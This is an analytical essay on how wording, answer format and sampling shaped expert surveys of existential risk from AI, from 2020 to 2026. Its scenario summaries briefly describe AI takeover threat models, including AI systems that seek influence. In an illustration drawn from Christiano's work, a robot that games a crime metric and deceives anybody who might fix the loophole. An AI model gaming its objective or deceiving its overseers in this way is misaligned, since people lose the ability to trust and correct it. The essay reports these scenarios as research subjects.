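The survey gave respondents Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". The survey gave three kinds of example. AI might cause the catastrophe directly, it might be a risk factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened, or humanity might survive but fall "permanently and drastically short of our full potential" through "suboptimal use of AI".

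The last example describes Future C, the value-eroded future, more closely than anything in the AI Impacts questions does. Future C counts as an existential catastrophe because filling most of the future with things of little worth is clearly a suboptimal use of AI, and the definition doesn't require that anybody die, lose power or give an order that an AI system disobeys. Future D, the permanent dictatorship with obedient AI, also counts, because better governance of AI could have prevented it. Unless worthy successors carry on after the last human, Future A counts too, even if the killer was a terrorist whose AI did as he asked. Future B counts if rule by AI systems wastes most of humanity's potential.

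Future E, the good future that falls short of the best, is again hard to classify. The phrase "full potential" compares it with the best that people could attain, which is a reason to count it as an existential catastrophe, but "drastically" is a reason not to. Bensinger had deliberately avoided phrases like "full potential".

A reader of the summary on LessWrong found a case that none of the five futures covers. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, a nuclear war that year ends civilisation for good, and a well-behaved AGI would have prevented the war. Humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI faster, so the definition counts it as caused by AI. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. One survey respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

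Another reader objected that one number then combines the risk from too much AI with the risk from too little, although the remedies are opposite. Someone told that experts see a 10% risk can't tell whether to stop research or fund more of it. The reply was that the survey asked what might go wrong, not what to do about it. That is reasonable, but the answers may include some risk from too little AI, which no other survey in this group would measure.

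### The answers

| Question about existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did and funded no more work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

Individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author had seen the unpublished paper.

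The mean estimate for any time was 23%, more than twice the median of 10%, so the estimates were skewed upward. If half of the respondents gave 10% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 36%. Roughly half of the mean risk was for a catastrophe more than 50 years away.

### How respondents divided the risk

In the main part of the survey, respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

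- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains "very little of what we value".
- Many AI systems turn out to have learned to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people care about, and people "permanently lose some influence over the future".
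- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse.
- Somebody misuses AI deliberately, outside such a war.
- Something else.

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else".

The scenario about easily measured goals is closest to a value-eroded future. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described it in the essay "What failure looks like". Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a robot police officer programmed to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes as hard as possible to report, then deceives anybody who might fix the loophole. If companies, schools and governments handed more and more decisions to such systems, their figures would improve while the things those figures were meant to measure got worse.

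A respondent who gave the median answer throughout would put the probability of this kind of catastrophe at only 1% to 1.25% (10% to 12.5% of a total of 10%). That figure doesn't cover all value-eroded futures. This scenario excluded cases in which AI systems also seize control, so a long erosion that ends in a takeover falls under another scenario. The scenario with the single hostile system is described as a future with little value, with no mention of anyone dying. "Something else", the largest category, could include almost anything. Some respondents described what they had in mind, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time.

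Respondents also had to accept that losing "some influence", the mild-sounding wording of the easily-measured-goals scenario, could be enough to ruin most of humanity's potential. Some researchers have since argued that it could be. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that distortions in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another until people irreversibly lose their influence over the systems they live in, and calls the result an existential catastrophe.

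The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. For the hostile system, the middle half of the answers lay between 5% and 20%. People in government and policy leaned slightly towards war and misuse, and people in technical work towards design failures. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as about a fair die), although Clarke and colleagues had told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

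### The gap between the two 2021 results

By the containment rule, the answers to this survey should have been higher than Bensinger's. Its definition covers nearly every future that counts under his intentions question, since humanity could have avoided a disaster by misaligned AI by developing or deploying AI differently. It also covers war, misuse and dictatorship. One exception comes from a respondent to Bensinger who feared that human preferences were too incoherent for any good outcome to have been available, in which case nothing humanity did with AI could have avoided the loss. Clarke agreed, writing that the difference in causes meant his results "should be even higher". They were much lower, with a median of 10% against Bensinger's 30% and a mean of 23% against 40%.

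The gap widens when the surveys are compared on similar causes. The median respondent to the earlier survey put 50% of the risk on the three scenarios caused by misaligned AI systems, which resemble the intentions question. Halving that survey's 10% and 23% gives 5% and about 12%. These figures are rough, since the people who saw the most danger may have divided it differently from the rest, and some misalignment risk was probably counted under "something else". Still, the comparison is nearer to 5% against 30% than to 10% against 30%.

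The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. At least half of the earlier group answered 10% or less, while no more than about a quarter of Bensinger's respondents answered below 15%. With groups of 75 and 43, a 25-point difference is nearly three standard errors.

**Who employed the respondents.** MIRI staff gave Bensinger much higher answers than anybody else, and they made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. In the earlier survey they made up 2%, or one of 43. Bensinger broke down his answers to the intentions question in his exchange with Clarke:

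| Respondents to the intentions question | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Named another employer | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| Named no employer | 16 | 45% | 35% |
| All who gave single numbers | 43 | 40% | 30% |

Employers may explain about half of the gap in means between the two surveys. The 22 people who named another employer had a mean only five points above the earlier survey's 23%, but that comparison overstates the effect of employers because it leaves out the 16 people in Bensinger's survey who named no employer, a gloomier group, and keeps the 32 such people in the earlier one. If MIRI staff were as likely as others to leave the box empty, about three of the 16 worked there. If those three also averaged 80%, everybody outside MIRI would average about 31%, and the gap in means would shrink from 17 points to eight.

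The medians hardly change. The median among the 22 was 26%, still 16 points above the earlier survey's 10%, so a surplus of pessimists at MIRI does not explain the large gap between the two groups' medians.

Bensinger's survey went to OpenAI and the earlier one did not, but that doesn't help explain the difference in results either. Respondents who named OpenAI had a mean of only 21%, below the 28% for the whole group of 22. The others in the group, at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, must therefore have averaged more than 28%. Clarke and colleagues had written to all three of those organisations, so where the two mailing lists overlapped, the answers Bensinger received were if anything further from the ones they received.

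The two surveys used different criteria for inviting people at those organisations. Clarke and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger invited anyone who worked on long-term AI topics. Bensinger guessed that the Clarke survey therefore reached more people who had spent a day on a careful forecast but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity, and fewer who worked on alignment every day. One recipient of the Clarke survey thought it had gone to a wider group, and that the less expert people in it might have relied on what they took to be the expert consensus.

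The ten governance and strategy researchers in Bensinger's survey had a median of 16.5% and a mean of 32% on the intentions question. This is only a crude check, but it suggests that even a sample made up entirely of similar researchers should have exceeded the earlier survey's median of 10% and mean of 23%. A surplus of governance researchers would therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

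Clarke suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, since people often skip definitions in surveys. Bensinger admitted to having made the same mistake when he was new to effective altruism, and he had worded his questions in terms of the future's value partly to keep others from making it. Astral Codex Ten explained at length a scenario in which nobody has to die, but then summed up the 10% as the chance "that unaligned AI will result in human extinction". The figure also covered war and misuse, and catastrophes that humanity survives.

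The answers about scenarios limit how much of the gap this misreading can explain. Anyone who thought only extinction counted should have given a probability near zero to the scenario in which people lose "some influence", but the median estimate was 10% or more. So at least half of those who estimated it were willing to count a loss of influence as an existential catastrophe when the survey described one, though they may still have forgotten such cases when they gave their overall figure. To explain the whole gap by itself, the misreading would have to have moved at least a quarter of the group from 15% or above to 10% or below. That seems too many for people who use the term professionally, but a smaller share is quite plausible.

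Clarke also suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds like something that happens often, though he took the two descriptions to mean much the same thing and thought the choice between them made no difference to his own estimate. Most lives, careers and countries turn out less well than they could have. Some of Bensinger's respondents did count mild disappointments as fitting the description.

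But the full definition in the earlier survey covers disappointing futures just as well. The effect, if there was one, must come from what people remembered when they chose a number. On that reading, Clarke's two suggestions describe a single wording effect, in which a term that recalls extinction lowers the answers and a phrase that recalls missed opportunities raises them. Comparing the two surveys can't separate the lowering from the raising.

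Bensinger's respondents typed a number, while respondents to the earlier survey chose from a list of 33 percentages. The list began at 0.0001% and included every whole percentage from 1 to 10, then steps of five up to 100. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger objected that so many fine gradations at the low end suggest to respondents that a low answer is normal. He also had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see a figure as high as 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

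These respondents said they were very unsure of their answers about scenarios, and the options offered influence unsure people more than people with a firm opinion. The middle option on the list is 20%, while the middle of a typed scale from 0 to 100 is 50%, so a respondent who drifts towards the centre would give a lower answer with the list. However, the same people gave a median of 25% when asked to imagine that nobody in their community did any more work on the problem. If that question came with the same list, the list did not keep the group's median in single figures, though it could still have lowered every answer somewhat.

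Bensinger's two questions took minutes, and he thought a short survey might attract people who were busier or less interested, but it is unclear whether such people would be more worried. It is easier to see how social pressure could have affected the numbers. One respondent to the August 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave 65% anyway, but others may have lowered their answers. Both surveys promised some anonymity, but the researcher collecting the answers in 2021 was known to think the risk was high, so respondents may have felt less embarrassed about sending him a large number.

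Bensinger's result may itself be unusually high. A reader who keeps a database of published estimates ranked it about fourth highest of some fifteen, and noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced clearly lower figures. The ranking is only a rough guide because the entries concern different outcomes and deadlines, but it suggests that something about Bensinger's sample or questions raised the answers, in addition to whatever lowered them in the earlier survey. The same reader went through the possible explanations, found none big enough alone, and settled for a combination of small effects.

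The respondents' employers and specialisms can account for about half of the gap in means and much less of the gap in medians. The rest presumably comes from the question wording and the answer format, but the two surveys differed in both, so nobody can work out how much each contributed. An experiment could have separated the two effects by giving each wording and each answer format to random halves of one group, though this field was barely large enough for it. With 75 respondents, the difference between two halves in the share answering above 10% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a 25-point effect would be barely detectable.

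### Five years on: "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment"

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

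The outcome resembles the one in the AI Impacts extinction-or-disempowerment questions, but the organisers left out "similarly" and "severe", so it is unclear how bad a loss of power must be to count. They also named no cause, so an attendee could count a pandemic or a nuclear war unrelated to AI. One wrote that most of their probability came from the after-effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. AI presumably accounts for most of the total in a group like this, but its share can't be worked out from this question.

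Several attendees complained that they could not tell what "disempowerment" meant. One asked how much control most people have over "what we spend our time doing even today". Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Others defined disempowerment partly by whether human values survive. One attendee would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, kept a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another took the word to mean that humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and distinguished this from a future in which people deliberately hand power to successors who share many of those values. These two respondents were answering a question about the erosion of human values, while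 somebody who counts any permanent loss of control as disempowerment would be answering one about power.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, an attendee gives 8% to extinction, 10% to a future in which AI systems take over and human values disappear, and 20% to one in which they take over and look after those values well. Counting extinction, the attendee would answer 38% if disempowerment means humans losing control and 18% if it means human values being lost.

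People who write about these risks have also found the word "disempowerment" ambiguous. According to *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post, some readers take it to imply extinction, others take it to mean a good outcome, and many people already feel "both disempowered and OK". According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the expected result of building AGI soon is that humanity survives but gets only a tiny part of what the universe had to offer, with no restrictions on the quality of life that fairly small resources can provide. A researcher who expected this would answer the summit's question with a very high probability, but could give a low one for extinction and might give "extremely bad" a probability of zero.

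Future D raises a different doubt. Nearly three-quarters of the attendees wanted the field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state. Their answers don't show whether they counted such a state as "human disempowerment" even though its ruler would be human.

These surveys can't safely be read as a trend. The summit's median of 25% is well above the median of 10% from August 2020, five and a half years earlier, but slightly below Bensinger's 30% from 2021. All three surveys went to people who work on these risks, but the invitations, definitions and causes differed each time. The difference in deadlines may matter least. The median attendee at the summit expected AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, by 2033, so few attendees can have thought that the main danger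 lay beyond 2100.

Selection is a further complication, because the organisers invited the attendees. A critic in the online discussion of the results estimated that the circle the organisers drew on represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that a meeting about existential risk attracts a certain kind of person, but thought the answers showed a wide range of views. This wide range is the most consistent finding across the three surveys. In each, some respondents answered 5% or less and others 95% or more.

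Concern may well have risen since 2020, as most of the attendees expected AGI within ten years. To measure the rise, somebody would have to ask a comparable group one of the old questions, with its original definition and list or blank box. Even then, the earlier result would remain in doubt, because two careful surveys of this community, nine months apart, produced medians that differed threefold.

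## Extinction alone, and how the form of the answer changes the number

Someone who gives "existential catastrophe" a 10% chance may still think AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, so researchers have to ask about literal extinction separately to learn what experts think about it. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

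The institute counted 169 participants (some summaries give 162), including 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods, and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. From June to October they argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would forecast.

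For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, the median AI expert 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general 4.75%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so the results so far don't show which group to trust. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

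### Futures that leave 5,000 people alive

Future A counts under this wording if AI causes it by 2100. Futures B, C, D and E leave far more than 5,000 people alive, so none of them counts. Forecasters could still disagree about the cause. Some teams counted deaths as caused by AI if they came from a nuclear war that AI helps to start, or from a military cyberweapon that escapes its makers, but another forecaster could attribute the same deaths to the generals.

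The limit of 5,000 also affected the arguments, because AI would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to reach it. Several teams gave low forecasts because some people live so remotely, citing two million inhabitants of the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. If AI killed everyone except those ten thousand, it would not count as extinction under the question's definition. A reader commenting on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023) guessed that many forecasters had been picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would mean they answered a broader question than the one asked.

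The tournament also asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.13% chance of happening by 2100, between five and six times the figure for extinction. The same people answered both questions in the same form, so the difference is a fairly clean measure of how much the description of the outcome matters.

A survey after the tournament is harder to interpret. Participants had to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median for 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people in the tournament. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The institute presents this as the effect of assuming AGI. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, and the later question, as the institute quotes it, did not specify a cause.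 In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds. Dropping AI as the cause could therefore explain some, and conceivably all, of the increase.

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them about a broader outcome, an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The concerned participants, all experts, gave it a 20% chance, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The sceptics' figure is lower than the 0.38% that superforecasters had given to extinction alone, because the organisers had picked people for their opinions.

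The tournament can't settle how far the AI Impacts answers refer to literal extinction, because its experts were a small, different group who had argued about the subject for months. Its AI experts gave extinction a median of 3%, more than half of the 5% median that researchers gave in 2023 to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. If the two groups were comparable, this would suggest that the researchers mostly had extinction in mind, contrary to Grace's impression from their comments.

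### One chance in X

The organisers asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. According to Williams, the graduates came largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' medians.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers changed the form of the question. Participants first saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

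| Extinction by 2100 | Median in per cent | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The probabilities fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. Judging by the medians, it was 40% in the first form and 50% in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but almost none of how dangerous any threat is in absolute terms.

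The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples that came before it. People mostly see odds of "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, so the form itself may suggest tiny chances. The examples may suggest them too, since a respondent who thinks extinction is less likely than a newborn becoming president has to answer below 1 in 10 million. To separate the two effects, the organisers could show one group the same rare events in percentages and ask for a percentage, and ask another group for odds after showing only ordinary events, such as a die landing on five.

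Neither set of answers deserves much trust as a forecast. Morris explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked about them, so the 5% may well be too high. The odds of 1 in 15 million look too low. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. That is more than a thousand times higher, and although humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, they also have nuclear weapons.

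### Whether researchers mean 5% when they type it

Graduates answered 5% and then 1 in 15 million, so the researchers who answered 5% in the AI Impacts survey may also have had a tiny probability in mind. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this.

Grace first considers someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number. That person would enter 0% or 1%, and Grace finds it hard to see how they would get to 5%. She accepts that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting those wouldn't affect the median and would barely affect the mean.

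This would be a good reply if respondents had a number in mind and rounded it. The graduates' answers suggest that many of them didn't, because their median moved from 1 in 15 million to 5%, which is too large a change for rounding to explain. It seems more likely that many graduates thought "small, but possible" and chose a number that looked small on the scale they were given. Researchers new to the subject could easily do the same.

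Grace also notes that if researchers who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, it is unclear what the many who gave answers as high as 10% or 50% mean. She would find it strange if researchers' true estimates included many above 10% but few around 5%. It would be less strange if some respondents had considered opinions and others chose a number on the spot.

The median would then change much more than the mean. On the general version in 2023, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them meant something close to zero, and everyone else meant the number they gave, the headline median would fall from 5% to nearly zero. The mean of 16.2% would still be at least 10.9%, because the answers below 10% contributed less than 5.3 points to it (0.53 × 10). The mean therefore depends more on whether the more worried respondents meant their answers.

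Third, she says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the odds to be more reliable than the percentages. Both claims are fair, and the comparison with mammals supports the second.

Finally, Grace argues that if the lower numbers were people's settled views, those who had thought longer about AI would have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. But their answers were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. This is her best reply, because people who have thought longer about AI are unlikely to be inventing a number on the spot. It isn't conclusive, since worried people have more reason to think about the subject, and most discussion of it uses percentages.

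Some evidence also suggests that people used to such questions are less sensitive to the form of the answer. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the fixed list of answers began at 0.0001%, and the median for existential catastrophe was still 10%. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the "1 in X" form to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, since many experts already had views and superforecasters are practised with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one among the graduates would cut estimates several hundredfold, and nobody has tested this on AI researchers.

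The tournament's briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. This could also have anchored the experts' forecasts towards 5%, though superforecasters had the same material and their forecasts ended up far below 5%.

### Agreeing, choosing a band and counting deaths

In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of computational linguists agreed that a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war was plausible. Each linguist had to decide how likely an event must be to count as plausible, and the result depends heavily on that threshold. If they had given their catastrophe the same probabilities that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave "extremely bad" outcomes, 38% would have agreed at a threshold of 10%, and 58% at a threshold of 5%. Someone who considers a 0.1% chance plausible could agree while being less worried than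 the median superforecaster.

The Harvard audience in 2026 answered in a different format. Each person chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%", which the form described as "very unlikely or impossible", to "above 95%". The AI researchers' median of 5% would fall at the edge of the lowest band. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the event about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he also co-wrote the paper on the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

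The mean of 50.5% before the talk counts each answer as the midpoint of its band. No midpoint is more than 10 points from the edge of its band, so the true mean was at least 40.5% if people chose the bands that matched their beliefs. That is 24 points above the researchers' 16.2%, so using midpoints can't explain the gap. The bands might still have influenced which answer people chose, because an undecided person could easily settle on the middle option, "Roughly a coin flip".

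The organisers had also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose an attendee gives catastrophe a 50% chance if nobody intervenes and 5% if governments do, and thinks the two cases equally likely. She would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 27.5% to the original AI Impacts question.

The makeup of the audience probably mattered more. The form also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a well-known 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording was the same each time, so most of these large differences must come from who was asked and when.

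After the event, the mean estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 points, to 56.9%, while the median moved up one 20-point band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The talk therefore looks about three times as persuasive if judged by the median instead of the mean.

In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Greek news site insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the medians:

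| By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Future A counts under this question, and the other four count only if AI also kills a tenth of humanity. A permanent dictatorship would count if it used AI to kill that many people, but a peaceful loss of all human power would not. A war that killed a billion people would count even if the survivors recovered completely, although it would be neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment.

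The experts' 5% by 2100 is half the median of 10% that AI researchers gave in 2024 to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. One person could consistently give both answers, even though the higher probability is for what seems the worse disaster, because either event could happen without the other and the AI Impacts question has no deadline.

The superforecasters' answer of 2.4% is close to the 2.13% they gave in 2022 for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The participants may have changed, and the 2022 question specified how quickly people had to die, so this doesn't prove that opinions stayed the same while AI advanced. It does show that superforecasters can give very similar answers years apart when the outcome and the form of the answer stay roughly the same. Adding a condition had a larger effect in 2026, when both groups' probabilities roughly doubled after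 the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress.

### The size of the effects

| What changed | Who answered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "AI advances" to "human inability to control" AI | AI researchers, 2023 (random groups) | Mean rose from 16.2% to 19.4% |
| One of five outcomes, "extremely bad", to a separate question on extinction or disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 (mostly the same people) | Mean rose from 9% to 16.2% |
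| More than 10% of humanity dies to extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | Median fell from 2.13% to 0.38% |
| Giving a year for a fixed probability to giving a probability for a fixed year | AI researchers, 2023 (random groups) | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI rose from 17 to 34 years |
| Percentages to "1 in X" with rare examples | College graduates | Median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million |

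The fourth row, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is the best evidence of how the form of the answer affects AI researchers' responses, because AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random. The effect, a doubling of the wait for HLMI, is large but similar in size to the wording effects in the rows above. The fall among the graduates is far larger, and nobody knows where between the two effects AI researchers would land.

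This uncertainty matters most in comparisons of small probabilities across groups. In percentages, the graduates' 2% for AI extinction is close to the AI experts' 3% and well above the superforecasters' 0.38%. In odds, the graduates' estimate is far below both groups'. Whether the public appears to share the experts' fears therefore depends on which form someone quotes, and the experts answered only in percentages.

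Comparisons between answers given in the same form are much safer, because any distortion from the percentage scale probably affected all three AI Impacts versions in a similar way. AI's steady share of the graduates' total suggests that rankings of risks may also survive a change of form. The median of 5% is the figure that most needs testing, and AI Impacts could test it by asking a random half of its next respondents for odds, without any examples.
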